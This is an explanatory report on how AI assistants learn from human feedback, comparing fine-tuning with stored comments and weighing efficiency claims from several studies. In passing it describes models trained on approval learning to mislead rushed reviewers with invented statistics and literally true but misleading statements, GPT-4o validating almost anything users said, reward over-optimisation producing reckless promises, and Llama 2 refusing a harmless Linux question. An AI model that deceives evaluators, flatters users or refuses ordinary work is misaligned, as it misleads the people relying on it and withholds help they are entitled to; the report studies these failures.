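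How far a product should be allowed to drift from its starting point depends on how many comparisons reviewers have made. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule for this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the greatest possible improvement grows with the square root of either the KL divergence, which measures drift, or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The sensible allowance for drift therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds only 0.69 to the allowance, whether the company starts from 1,000 or from 100,000. They tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the best achievable quality far better than a straight line did. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human reviewers, and they have not yet tested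 the rule while training an assistant by reinforcement learning.

Fresh reviews, by contrast, repair the reward model. Training makes the reward model's mistakes common enough for reviewers to notice. Before training, a sample of 100 replies would contain perhaps one reckless promise, which a reviewer might miss. After training with a penalty of 0.25, a sample of the same size would contain about 72. An expert can mark these down, and the next reward model will score them correctly.

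Gao and colleagues estimated how much this could help. For reinforcement learning, their results fitted the curve

real quality = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5. Quality peaks at 1.4, when d is 2.7, and is back at its starting level when d is 7.4. Now suppose the developers cover the same distance of 7.4 in two equal rounds and build a new reward model from fresh comparisons in between. Each round covers only 3.7, where the curve is still high, and the total gain comes to about 2.6. In general, k rounds add b × d × ln k. This is arithmetic on a fitted curve. It assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it by running several rounds.

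The timing of the fresh reviews probably also matters. Ye and Benton (2026) found in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* that over-optimisation was hard to reverse once it had set in, so in part of their study they checked for it regularly and updated the reward model as soon as it appeared.

### Storing feedback and leaving the weights alone

A company can also keep a comment as text, without first turning it into a score or a rewritten reply. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes a chatbot, Knowledge Assistant, that works this way. It answers questions using a company's own documents. One component writes a search query, another fetches documents, and another writes the answer.

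In the article's example, someone asks a database company's chatbot how to work with dates in SQL, a language for querying databases. The chatbot recommends weekofyear(), a function that exists in some versions of SQL, such as MySQL, but not in PostgreSQL, which this company's users prefer. An expert comments that the answer should be compatible with PostgreSQL, and the system records the comment in its memory.

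Later a user asks how to get the difference between two dates in SQL, without mentioning PostgreSQL. The system compares the question with its stored comments and retrieves the expert's remark because it is relevant. It passes the remark to the search component, which adds PostgreSQL to its query to find the right pages, and to the answering component, which writes a reply for PostgreSQL. Nobody has retrained anything or reviewed a question about date differences. Databricks reports large gains from small numbers of such comments.

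The system has to settle two things that the expert never specified. Databricks calls them scoping and assignment.

**Scoping** means deciding which future questions a comment applies to. The PostgreSQL comment should affect every question about SQL but not a question about which tool to use for drawing charts. That case is fairly easy because the comment mentions its subject. "Too cold" is harder because it doesn't. If the system applies "Too cold" too narrowly, the expert has to repeat it for the customer with the late parcel. If the system applies it too broadly, the assistant will console somebody who only asked for a copy of an invoice. Searching for similar text may not help much, since a calm question about changing a payment method shares more words with the original complaint than an angry message about a parcel does.

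**Assignment** means deciding which part of the system should change. "Too cold" calls for a change to the component that writes the answer. If the expert had written that reversals now take ten days, the fault might lie in an outdated document that the search component keeps finding, and an instruction to the answering component would hide the fault without fixing it. In *Introducing Agent Bricks*, Meng, Uhlenhuth and colleagues give the example of a comment telling the system to ignore all data from before May 1990, which naturally belongs in a filter on the database. They say a comment might also change the search method, the prompts or the order in which the system carries out its steps.

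They also object to pasting every instruction into a single prompt, which they call brittle and argue doesn't carry over to systems with many components. Instructions written months apart can also contradict each other, and nobody notices until a customer gets a strange reply.

### Principles and remembered cases

Databricks' MemAlign, which adapts AI graders and not the assistant itself, handles scoping by keeping comments in two forms. When an expert explains a verdict, a language model extracts a general principle from the explanation. For the double charge, the principle might be that a reply to a frustrated customer should begin with reassurance. MemAlign can also keep the case itself, with the customer's message, the reply and the expert's verdict, particularly when the grader judged it wrongly.

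The grader receives all the principles every time it judges a reply, but only the past cases that most resemble that reply, usually a handful. Databricks compares this to a judge with a rulebook and a case history. In the double-charge example, the principle also applies to the late parcel, even though the two messages have few words in common. Past cases help with replies that are hard to describe by rule, such as one that apologises in the right place but still sounds like a form letter. When Databricks removed either the principles or the past cases, the grader's performance dropped.

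Both ways of storing feedback have drawbacks. The list of principles grows as experts comment, and the grader has to read all of it for every reply. Each principle is also a language model's guess at what the expert meant, and it can apply more broadly than the expert intended. Searching the stored cases adds as much as a second to each judgement.

An adapted grader changes the assistant only indirectly. A company might use its verdicts to choose between two versions of the assistant, or use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a comment first stored as text ends up influencing the assistant's weights.

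### How the two methods compare

| | Changing the weights | Storing the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Acts on every reply, but developers must repeat the training for a new model | Carries over to a new model, but acts only when the system retrieves it |
| Reversibility | Developers return to an earlier version | Staff delete or rewrite one record |
| Inspection | Developers test the model's behaviour | Anyone can read the records, though their effect still needs testing |
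| Reach | Spreads to requests unlike the reviewed ones | Stays mostly with requests that match the record |

The difference in durability matters most when a company replaces its model. A support company that fine-tuned its old model must train the new one too, and many of its old comparisons will be less useful because comparisons work best on a model's own outputs. It can reuse its stored comments without this work, since "Reversals take ten days" is as useful to the new model as to the old one. On the other hand, a fine-tuned assistant keeps its tone without having to retrieve anything, while a stored comment has no effect on a reply if the system fails to retrieve it.

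Developers can usually reverse a change to a model's weights by going back to the previous version, but this also discards whatever the update had improved. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on 28 April because the model had started to validate almost anything users said. Developers have no simple way to remove one reviewer's bad judgement from a trained model, because training spreads its influence across a very large number of weights. In MemAlign, by contrast, an expert can delete or overwrite a single record if their view has changed or if a customer's details should no longer be there.

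Stored feedback is easier to inspect than feedback trained into a model's weights. A manager can read the comment about reassurance, see who wrote it and check which replies it affected, but has to read some replies to find out how the model interprets "reassurance". Nobody can read a preference for warmth in the weights. If there is a reward model, developers can probe it, for instance by scoring the same reply with and without an emoji.

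Training on feedback changes a product's behaviour more broadly than rewriting its prompt does. More than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' training data was in English and little of it covered computer code, yet the trained model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. In Ye and Benton's experiments, rewriting the assistant's prompt based on feedback achieved much less of the possible improvement than training did.

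Feedback can also have side effects because it changes behaviour beyond the reviewed examples. Training on human feedback made Ouyang and colleagues' model worse at some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English. They reduced the damage by mixing pre-training text back into the process, and labellers liked the replies just as much. Lambert gives an example from 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program, because its developers had trained it to be cautious about violence.

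For the support company, this suggests keeping facts that change, such as how long a reversal takes, in documents and stored comments, where staff can correct them in a minute. Tone is a better candidate for training, because it should be right in every reply, including replies to complaints that no expert has commented on. But if the reviewers misjudge tone, training could spread that mistake to every reply too.

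## The efficiency claims and what was counted

Developers call both fine-tuning and stored feedback efficient, but they can mean four different things. If the support company says its assistant efficiently learned to handle billing complaints, it could mean that reviewers read only a tiny share of the replies the assistant wrote during training, or that training used little computing compared with building the original model. It could also mean that the company needed few reviewed examples in total, or that its billing experts spent little time on the work.

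A method can use few examples, or review only a small share of a product's replies, and still take a lot of labor. Reviewers who read 50,000 replies out of 100 million have read only 0.05% of them, but at five minutes each that is more than 4,000 hours of work. A set of 80 examples is small, but if a professional writes each one to a researcher's outline, the set may take longer to produce than 800 clicks on a thumbs-up button. An efficiency claim also depends on what the developers compared their method with and who judged the results.

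### Few reviews for a lot of practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) made the best-known early claim, that programs could learn simulated robot tasks and video games with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the simulated world. Programs that learn such tasks by trial and error can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore had people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, trained a reward model on their choices, and let the programs practise against it.

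The team could check this result well because the benchmark tasks already have scores, such as points in a game. They hid the score from the program during training, used it to measure the outcome, and compared the program with one trained on the score. With 700 comparisons per task, their program came close to the score-trained one on all eight robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, their program matched or beat the score-trained one on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

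The simulated backflip is probably the most famous result. The team taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The benchmark has no score for backflips, and the team's evidence was a video. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, whereas contractors gave it for most of the other tasks. Two years later, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared two ways of teaching a backflip with 350 annotations each. A method that also used one video of the movement did one more backflip than comparisons alone, and as many as a program trained on a hand-written score.

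A company can learn little about its own costs from the share of interactions that people review, because that share falls whenever the program practises longer. Christiano and colleagues also taught a program to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly one comparison for every 3,000 frames. Another 4 million frames with the same comparisons would have halved that share without saving reviewers any time. Similarly, the support company's assistant could write a million practice replies over a weekend. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, the company could report that they had read only 0.1%, but nobody would have read the rest anyway.

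The team also reported time and cost. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. The team concluded that cutting the feedback further would bring diminishing returns. That makes sense for questions almost anyone can answer, such as which clip shows the robot moving better. But five hours from someone who knows the billing system, at the $50 an hour that one Project Lily contractor reported, would cost $250, ten times the cost of the computing.

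The small share also depended on when people gave the feedback. When the team collected all of it at the start of training, the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Little computing compared with the original training

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work done in a day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning a model of that size on demonstrations took 4.9 (0.13% as much), and the version trained by reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%).

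People often quote these figures together with the paper's headline result, that labellers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with only 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3. But the computing figures are for tuning the large model, whereas the headline result compares a small tuned model with a large untuned one. That result shows that feedback pleased the labellers more than making the model over a hundred times bigger did, but not that the small model had as much knowledge. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion model did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, although tuning improved the larger models.

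The tuned models' advantage also depends on the baseline. GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, and labellers preferred the large tuned model to it 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples. Most of these labellers had also supplied the training data, which could have favoured the tuned models, so the team hired other labellers who had produced none of it. Their preferences were similar.

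The computing figures don't include human labour. About 40 contractors read at least 132,000 replies for the rankings alone, and they also wrote demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had, but they didn't give a figure for the labour in that comparison. Their ratio also dates from 2022, and developers now do a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. That training takes computing but no reviewers.

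A support company that rents its model has little use for this comparison, because it never paid for the original training. It needs to know how tuning compares with other ways of using feedback. Databricks makes a claim of that kind for MemAlign, its tool for adapting AI graders with stored comments. Databricks reports that, on average over ten datasets, MemAlign cost $0.03 and took about 40 seconds to learn from up to 50 examples. Three prompt optimisers, which are programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score best, cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes on the same measure.

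MemAlign saves little money compared with the cost of the expert's time. If an expert paid $50 an hour spends two minutes on each of 50 examples, the feedback costs about $83, while MemAlign saves at most $5. The time saved matters more, because an expert can correct the grader and see the effect within a minute, while still remembering what was wrong.

MemAlign's quality advantage was smaller than its speed advantage. On examples it hadn't seen, it beat the optimisers at judging whether answers were correct and roughly tied with them on the other four kinds of judgement. On examples it had already seen, it often got more than 90% right while the optimisers levelled off in the 70s and 80s, but that is expected because it stores past cases and looks them up.

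### Few examples in total

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, two OpenAI researchers, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), showed that a very small dataset could bring GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects, such as terrorism, mental health and body image, closer to positions they had set out in advance. They fine-tuned the model on 80 questions with written answers. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science, and only ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects on which the model had done badly. The answers ran from 40 to 340 words each, so together they came to between 3,200 and 27,200 words.

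To test the result, the researchers asked each model 40 new questions on the sensitive subjects and collected three answers to each. Three human raters scored how well each answer matched the intended position, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The tuned models scored higher than the untuned ones, and the gain was largest in the largest models. Software that estimates toxicity also gave the tuned models better scores. Good writing alone did not explain the improvement. Other models, tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that took no particular stance, had toxicity scores between those of the untuned models and the models tuned on the 80 examples.

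The design is careful for such a small project, and 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the training examples. But the count of 80 training examples leaves out much of the work. The researchers chose the subjects, wrote the positions and the guidelines for the answers, hired a professional writer, checked the drafts, and repeated the process once after seeing early results. The final test alone took 360 human ratings per model, more than four times the number of training examples. That test covered only American English and consisted almost entirely of questions and answers.

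In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from a few sensitive subjects to a general assistant. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its replies to 300 test requests with those of other assistants. They preferred LIMA's reply, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca set.

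The 43% counts ties in LIMA's favour. Crowd workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of comparisons. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's reply to its own 19% of the time. LIMA also had gaps where it had few examples. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it safely answered 6 of 10 malicious test requests.

The 1,000 examples also relied on a lot of human judgement. The team wrote 200 of the answers themselves, which they called laborious, and took 750 examples from online forums and how-to sites. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote on answers. The team accepted only answers with a score of at least 10, so those 400 answers had received at least 4,000 votes in total. The team didn't have to pay for these votes, but the support company couldn't get anything like them for free, because forum users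 don't vote on its replies about refunds.

Even before LIMA, the number of examples was a poor guide to a model's quality. Ouyang and colleagues tuned versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Those versions did slightly worse on customers' requests than the version tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. Customers mostly wanted text written or ideas suggested, whereas the public collections contained many classification and short-answer tasks that software could mark.

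Later work supports part of LIMA's claim. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes a recurring finding that small, curated sets can match or beat large, loosely filtered ones. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also reports opposing evidence, including work that found steady gains as fine-tuning data grew. These results are compatible if a small, good set beats a large, poor one but a large, good set beats both.

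Whether careful selection made LIMA's examples so effective is also less clear than it seemed in 2023. Other researchers took the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca, the set LIMA had beaten, and reported that these worked better than LIMA's. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-weight model on each set under many training settings, and which set looked better depended on the settings. Comparing two small datasets at a single setting therefore gives only weak evidence about either.

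Training on selected subsets of comparisons has also worked well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that models trained on 50% to 64% of a set of comparisons won an average of 13.58% more often than models trained on the full set. They also found that a comparison which helps one model can harm another, so a company can't buy one "good" dataset and use it for every model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, got better results from 30% of the data than from all of it. Both methods select from existing comparisons, so they save computing but not the work of making the comparisons.

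Collecting fewer judgements in the first place is harder, and a Google DeepMind team reports the largest recent gain. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the assistant continually as people's choices come in, and use the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to explore next. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 choices collected beforehand, a measured tenfold gain. They expect a million choices with their method to match a billion with ordinary training, but this thousandfold gain is extrapolated well beyond the data, and checking it directly would take a billion choices.

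Among current products, Databricks makes the most striking claim, for its Knowledge Assistant chatbot, which stores experts' comments. The company says that as few as 4 comments drastically improved the chatbot's answers and that 32 more than quadrupled their quality compared with systems that don't learn from feedback. It tested the chatbot on questions about Databricks' own documentation, including questions that had received no comments. One AI grader scored how well answers matched reference answers (completeness), and another scored how well they met the experts' expectations (adherence). With up to 32 comments, completeness rose by 12 percentage points, and adherence rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%.

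Databricks sells this product, ran the test itself and used AI to grade the answers. It wrote short comments from a list of expectations it already had, rather than collecting experts' reactions to the answers. It then gave the comments to the chatbot and measured whether the answers met the expectations. Adherence was bound to start low, since nobody had told the chatbot the expectations. The 80% is still a real result, because a system could easily fail to apply a comment to a new question. But it mainly shows that the chatbot follows clear, consistent comments. A support company's experts might give four comments that conflict, or object to something nobody had thought to list.

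The test also gave the rival systems no comments. Pasting the same 32 comments into a rival's instructions would be an obvious comparison and take almost no effort. It would show how much of the gain comes from having the comments and how much from Databricks' way of storing and retrieving them. Databricks argues that long lists of pasted instructions are brittle, but 32 short comments make a fairly short list.

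The 12-point rise in completeness is the much smaller of the two numbers, but it is perhaps the more persuasive, because the reference answers weren't written to match the comments.

### Little expert time

Expert time is often the main limit, because a company can rent more computers within minutes but may have only three people who understand its billing rules. Most studies count the examples an expert judges rather than the minutes spent, which makes it hard to compare comments with scores or choices. A comment takes longer to write than a score takes to enter, so it has to improve the system more to justify the extra time.

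Databricks used MemAlign to compare giving the grader labels only, comments only, or both. Comments had only a slight advantage over labels with five examples or fewer, and the gap narrowed as more examples were added. Databricks advises experts to explain their reasoning if they have time for only a handful of examples, and says that labels alone could otherwise be enough. The test used a single dataset, on whether a model had interpreted technical terms correctly.

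Comments helped more in a study that used them for training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained two graders, each with about 8 billion weights, to write a critique before choosing the better of two replies. Graders that were also rewarded when their arguments overlapped with those in human critiques consistently outperformed graders rewarded only for the right choice. The human critiques improved the result from the same number of examples, but people had to spend time writing them.

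*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tested comments from 26 participants in a much simpler setting. Each participant could see the path that a program had to learn to follow across a grid. They watched the program's attempt and typed a comment that referred to landmarks on the grid, such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet". A language model turned the comment into labels for particular squares. After four rounds, comments from people who had received guidance on phrasing worked better than choices between two paths. The researchers again counted rounds of feedback, although typing directions takes longer than picking a path.

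The most thorough recent study of scarce expert judgement is Ye and Benton's, from Stanford and Anthropic in June 2026. They trained models on two tasks that software can't mark. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project. A much stronger model acted as the expert and gave each output a detailed critique and a score out of 100. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. For most of the training, a weaker grader based on the same model as the writer supplied the rewards. Ye and Benton studied how much of the expert's feedback this weaker grader needed.

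The researchers first measured the gain from training each writer directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judged outputs. The stories improved by 39 points and the plans by 18. The researchers then rated every other method by the percentage of that gain it recovered, so recovering 35% means about 14 points for the stories but only about 6 for the plans. The 100% mark involves some judgement, because they stopped the direct training by hand once the outputs became too repetitive.

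| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader without expert guidance | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the writer's prompt from feedback | None | 25% |
| Expert feedback in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader, smaller budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
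| Fine-tuning the grader, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In rough outline, the in-prompt method for the stories had the strong model read ten outputs with the expert's critiques and write the weaker grader a rubric, which is a marking guide with points for each quality. The researchers generated 20 such rubrics, checked how closely each reproduced the expert's scores on 800 outputs, and combined the best three. After every 50 steps of training, they asked the expert to judge 100 new outputs, and they rewrote the rubrics when the expert's scores began to fall.

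The four rounds used about 3,000 expert judgements, mostly to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimisation. Each rubric needed only ten critiques. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a grader whose rubric came from ten comments, even if it had needed thousands of other judgements to find out which rubric was good. Performance improved little after the first round.

For the research plans, the in-prompt result looks weak next to the baseline. It used thirty times fewer judgements, but the 35% it recovered was no better than the 39% Haiku reached by training against its own unguided grading. Even that baseline needed the expert to say when to stop. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance. If they are right, a company that upgrades its grader may find that some of its guidance no longer helps.

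Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. For the stories, the largest budget, 20,000 expert judgements plus 10,000 in each later round, recovered the whole gain. The smallest, 3,000 plus 1,500 a round, recovered about 80%. For the plans, the smallest budget recovered the whole gain. But fine-tuning on only a few judgements made the story grader agree with the expert less than it had before training, so a company can't start this way with 30 comments.

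Fresh judgements also mattered. In the story setting, Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning with graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had been given only outputs from the untrained writer, did not.

The study also tested whether the critiques mattered or only the scores did. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as many judgements as the largest budget, led the writer to over-optimise within 200 training steps in every round. Graders trained on critiques without scores did as well as graders trained on both. This is good evidence that the critiques matter. However, the score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, and some of the difference may come from that.

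Asking the expert to judge the outputs on which the weak grader was least consistent, or disagreed most with the expert, gave no better rubrics or prompts than picking outputs at random. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Asghari and colleagues, however, partly credit their tenfold gain to how they chose what to explore. The amount of feedback may explain the difference, since a prompt holds only five or ten examples and a reward model can learn from thousands.

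The expert time required depends on what is being reviewed. If 3,000 judgements are a fiftieth of what direct training on the stories needed, then a twentieth is about 7,500. An expert who took 20 minutes to read each story and write a detailed critique would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Replies about double charges are much shorter. At a minute each, 7,500 would take 125 hours, which three billing experts could finish in a couple of weeks if they did nothing else.

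Ye and Benton acknowledge the study's limits. They tested two tasks, with one or two training runs per method and no human expert. The strong model both supplied the feedback and judged the results, so the percentages measure how efficiently a weak grader can learn to imitate one particular expert, not whether readers would enjoy the stories. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by four or five points between readings, and scores from a group of human experts would probably vary more, since the experts would also disagree with each other.

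### The main claims side by side

| Claim | Unit counted | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: feedback on under 1% of interactions | Reviews per unit of practice | A program that could see the true score | The benchmark's own score |
| Christiano and colleagues: 900 comparisons for a backflip | Comparisons, and under an hour of time | None | The researchers, from video |
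| Ouyang and colleagues: 60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640 | Computing | The original training of GPT-3 | None needed for the cost |
| Ouyang and colleagues: 1.3 billion weights preferred to 175 billion | Model size | Untuned GPT-3 | Labellers, mostly those who supplied the training data |
| Solaiman and Dennison: 80 examples | Written answers | Untuned models, and models tuned on neutral text | Human raters who didn't know which model wrote what, and toxicity software |
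| Zhou and colleagues: 1,000 examples | Selected or written answers | Five other assistants, one tuned on 52,000 examples | Crowd workers, and GPT-4 |
| Databricks, Knowledge Assistant: 4 and 32 comments | Comments | Systems that received no comments | Two AI graders |
| Databricks, MemAlign: $0.03 and 40 seconds | Computing cost and waiting time, for up to 50 examples | Three prompt optimisers | Agreement with the datasets' labels |
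| Ye and Benton, feedback in the prompt: up to 35% of the gain with 30 to 50 times fewer judgements | Expert judgements | Training directly on the expert's scores | The model that played the expert |
| Ye and Benton, fine-tuned grader: 80% to 100% of the gain with 3 to 20 times fewer judgements | Expert judgements | Training directly on the expert's scores | The model that played the expert |

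## Why a few reviewed examples might be enough

Small amounts of feedback have sometimes worked well, as LIMA's 1,000 examples did. A company that wants the same result for its own product needs to know why they worked. Developers rarely explain the reasoning in full, but the argument that a few examples can be enough has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Judging an output is easier than producing it, so people can give good feedback quickly.
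2. The model can already behave as its developers want, so feedback only has to select that behaviour.
3. What the model learns from reviewed examples carries over to cases that nobody reviewed.
4. Reviewers' mistakes cancel out.

Therefore, a small number of reviewed examples can steer everything the product does.

Each premise holds for some kinds of behaviour and fails for others, and tone fares much better than facts.

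### Judging an output is easier than producing it

Most people can tell a kind reply from a cold one, even if they would struggle to write either. Checking facts is often harder. An assistant can promise in one sentence that a customer's refund will arrive tonight, but a reviewer may need ten minutes in the billing system to find out that the promise is false.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reviewers who are short of time. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed two simple tests, because the team had noticed that people usually check a program by writing two or three tests.

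Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the passage, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told either group whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

| | Questions, reward model built for the task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
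| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct in any of the three set-ups. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between the two answers, which would be wrong half the time. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Some answers cited invented statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests, which wrong programs often passed.

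Other researchers have since found serious problems with the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When they supplied the full text to both models and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

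Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They pointed out that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that real reviewers can't check a long article in a few minutes either.

The critique greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about training on human feedback in general. The experiment is still fairly good evidence about feedback from judges who can't see the facts, such as Project Lily's reviewers when they score a reply about a refund. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

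Separate work with different tests supports the same conclusion. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers trained a model on feedback until more than 80% of its replies earned the top rating, a 48% increase. The training also increased its use of empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims in a simulated marketplace. It also paltered more, meaning it misled people with statements that were literally true. A support assistant might do this by telling the customer that "most reversals are quick".

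So the premise holds for tone, format, and any fact that a reviewer can look up in the time allowed. The support company could make it hold for refunds too by showing reviewers the customer's billing record beside each reply.

### The model can already behave as wanted

Zhou and colleagues named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in their LIMA paper. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Pre-training data includes many warm replies to angry customers and many curt ones. On this view, the comment "too cold" tells the model which kind of reply to write, without teaching it anything new about warmth.

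Some of LIMA's smaller experiments fit the idea that examples only have to indicate a style. The model could hold a conversation even though its training set contained only single exchanges, and adding just 30 hand-written dialogues made it much better at this. In tests on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers both raised quality, while more examples of the same kind did little.

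Reasoning is harder to explain this way. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. The maths copy solved 46.5% of a set of school maths problems, and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. It apparently favoured their chatty presentation and missed the wrong sums, so persuasive errors can mislead AI graders too.

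In the same study, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number grew into the thousands. Accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied it by roughly the same factor.

Part of the dispute is about words, because "knowledge" and "abilities" are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measure of task complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task using a given model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task needs was already in the model.

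Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the team searched for short programs, which give an upper limit on it. Before adaptation, the pre-trained models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the storage of 90 words of plain text, brought the largest model to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, brought it to 78.4%, and programs much longer than that hardly helped further.

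These results suggest that a little information provides most of the performance, while the last few points may need far more than anyone has tried. A few examples could therefore make the support company's assistant decent at a task it can already partly do, but the company shouldn't expect it to keep improving at the same rate.

#### Private rules

All of those tests used skills that are common on the public web, such as school maths and translation into French. A company's own billing rules aren't there, so pre-training on other people's text can't teach a model how long that company takes to reverse a double charge. Feedback on a private rule therefore has to give the model new information, whereas feedback on tone selects from what it has already learned.

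Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, counting a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them damaged its existing knowledge. After training only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had previously answered reliably, compared with 97.5% after training for the same time on facts it sometimes got right.

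Stopping early avoids most of this damage, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar loss, of about 15 percentage points on known facts, which disappeared when the researchers left the new facts out of training.

Putting a fact in the prompt works better than teaching it by fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events too recent for their model to know, and asked questions that needed an event plus one further step of reasoning. A version of the model trained for such reasoning got 55% right when they taught it the events by fine-tuning, and 71% when they put the relevant event in the prompt.

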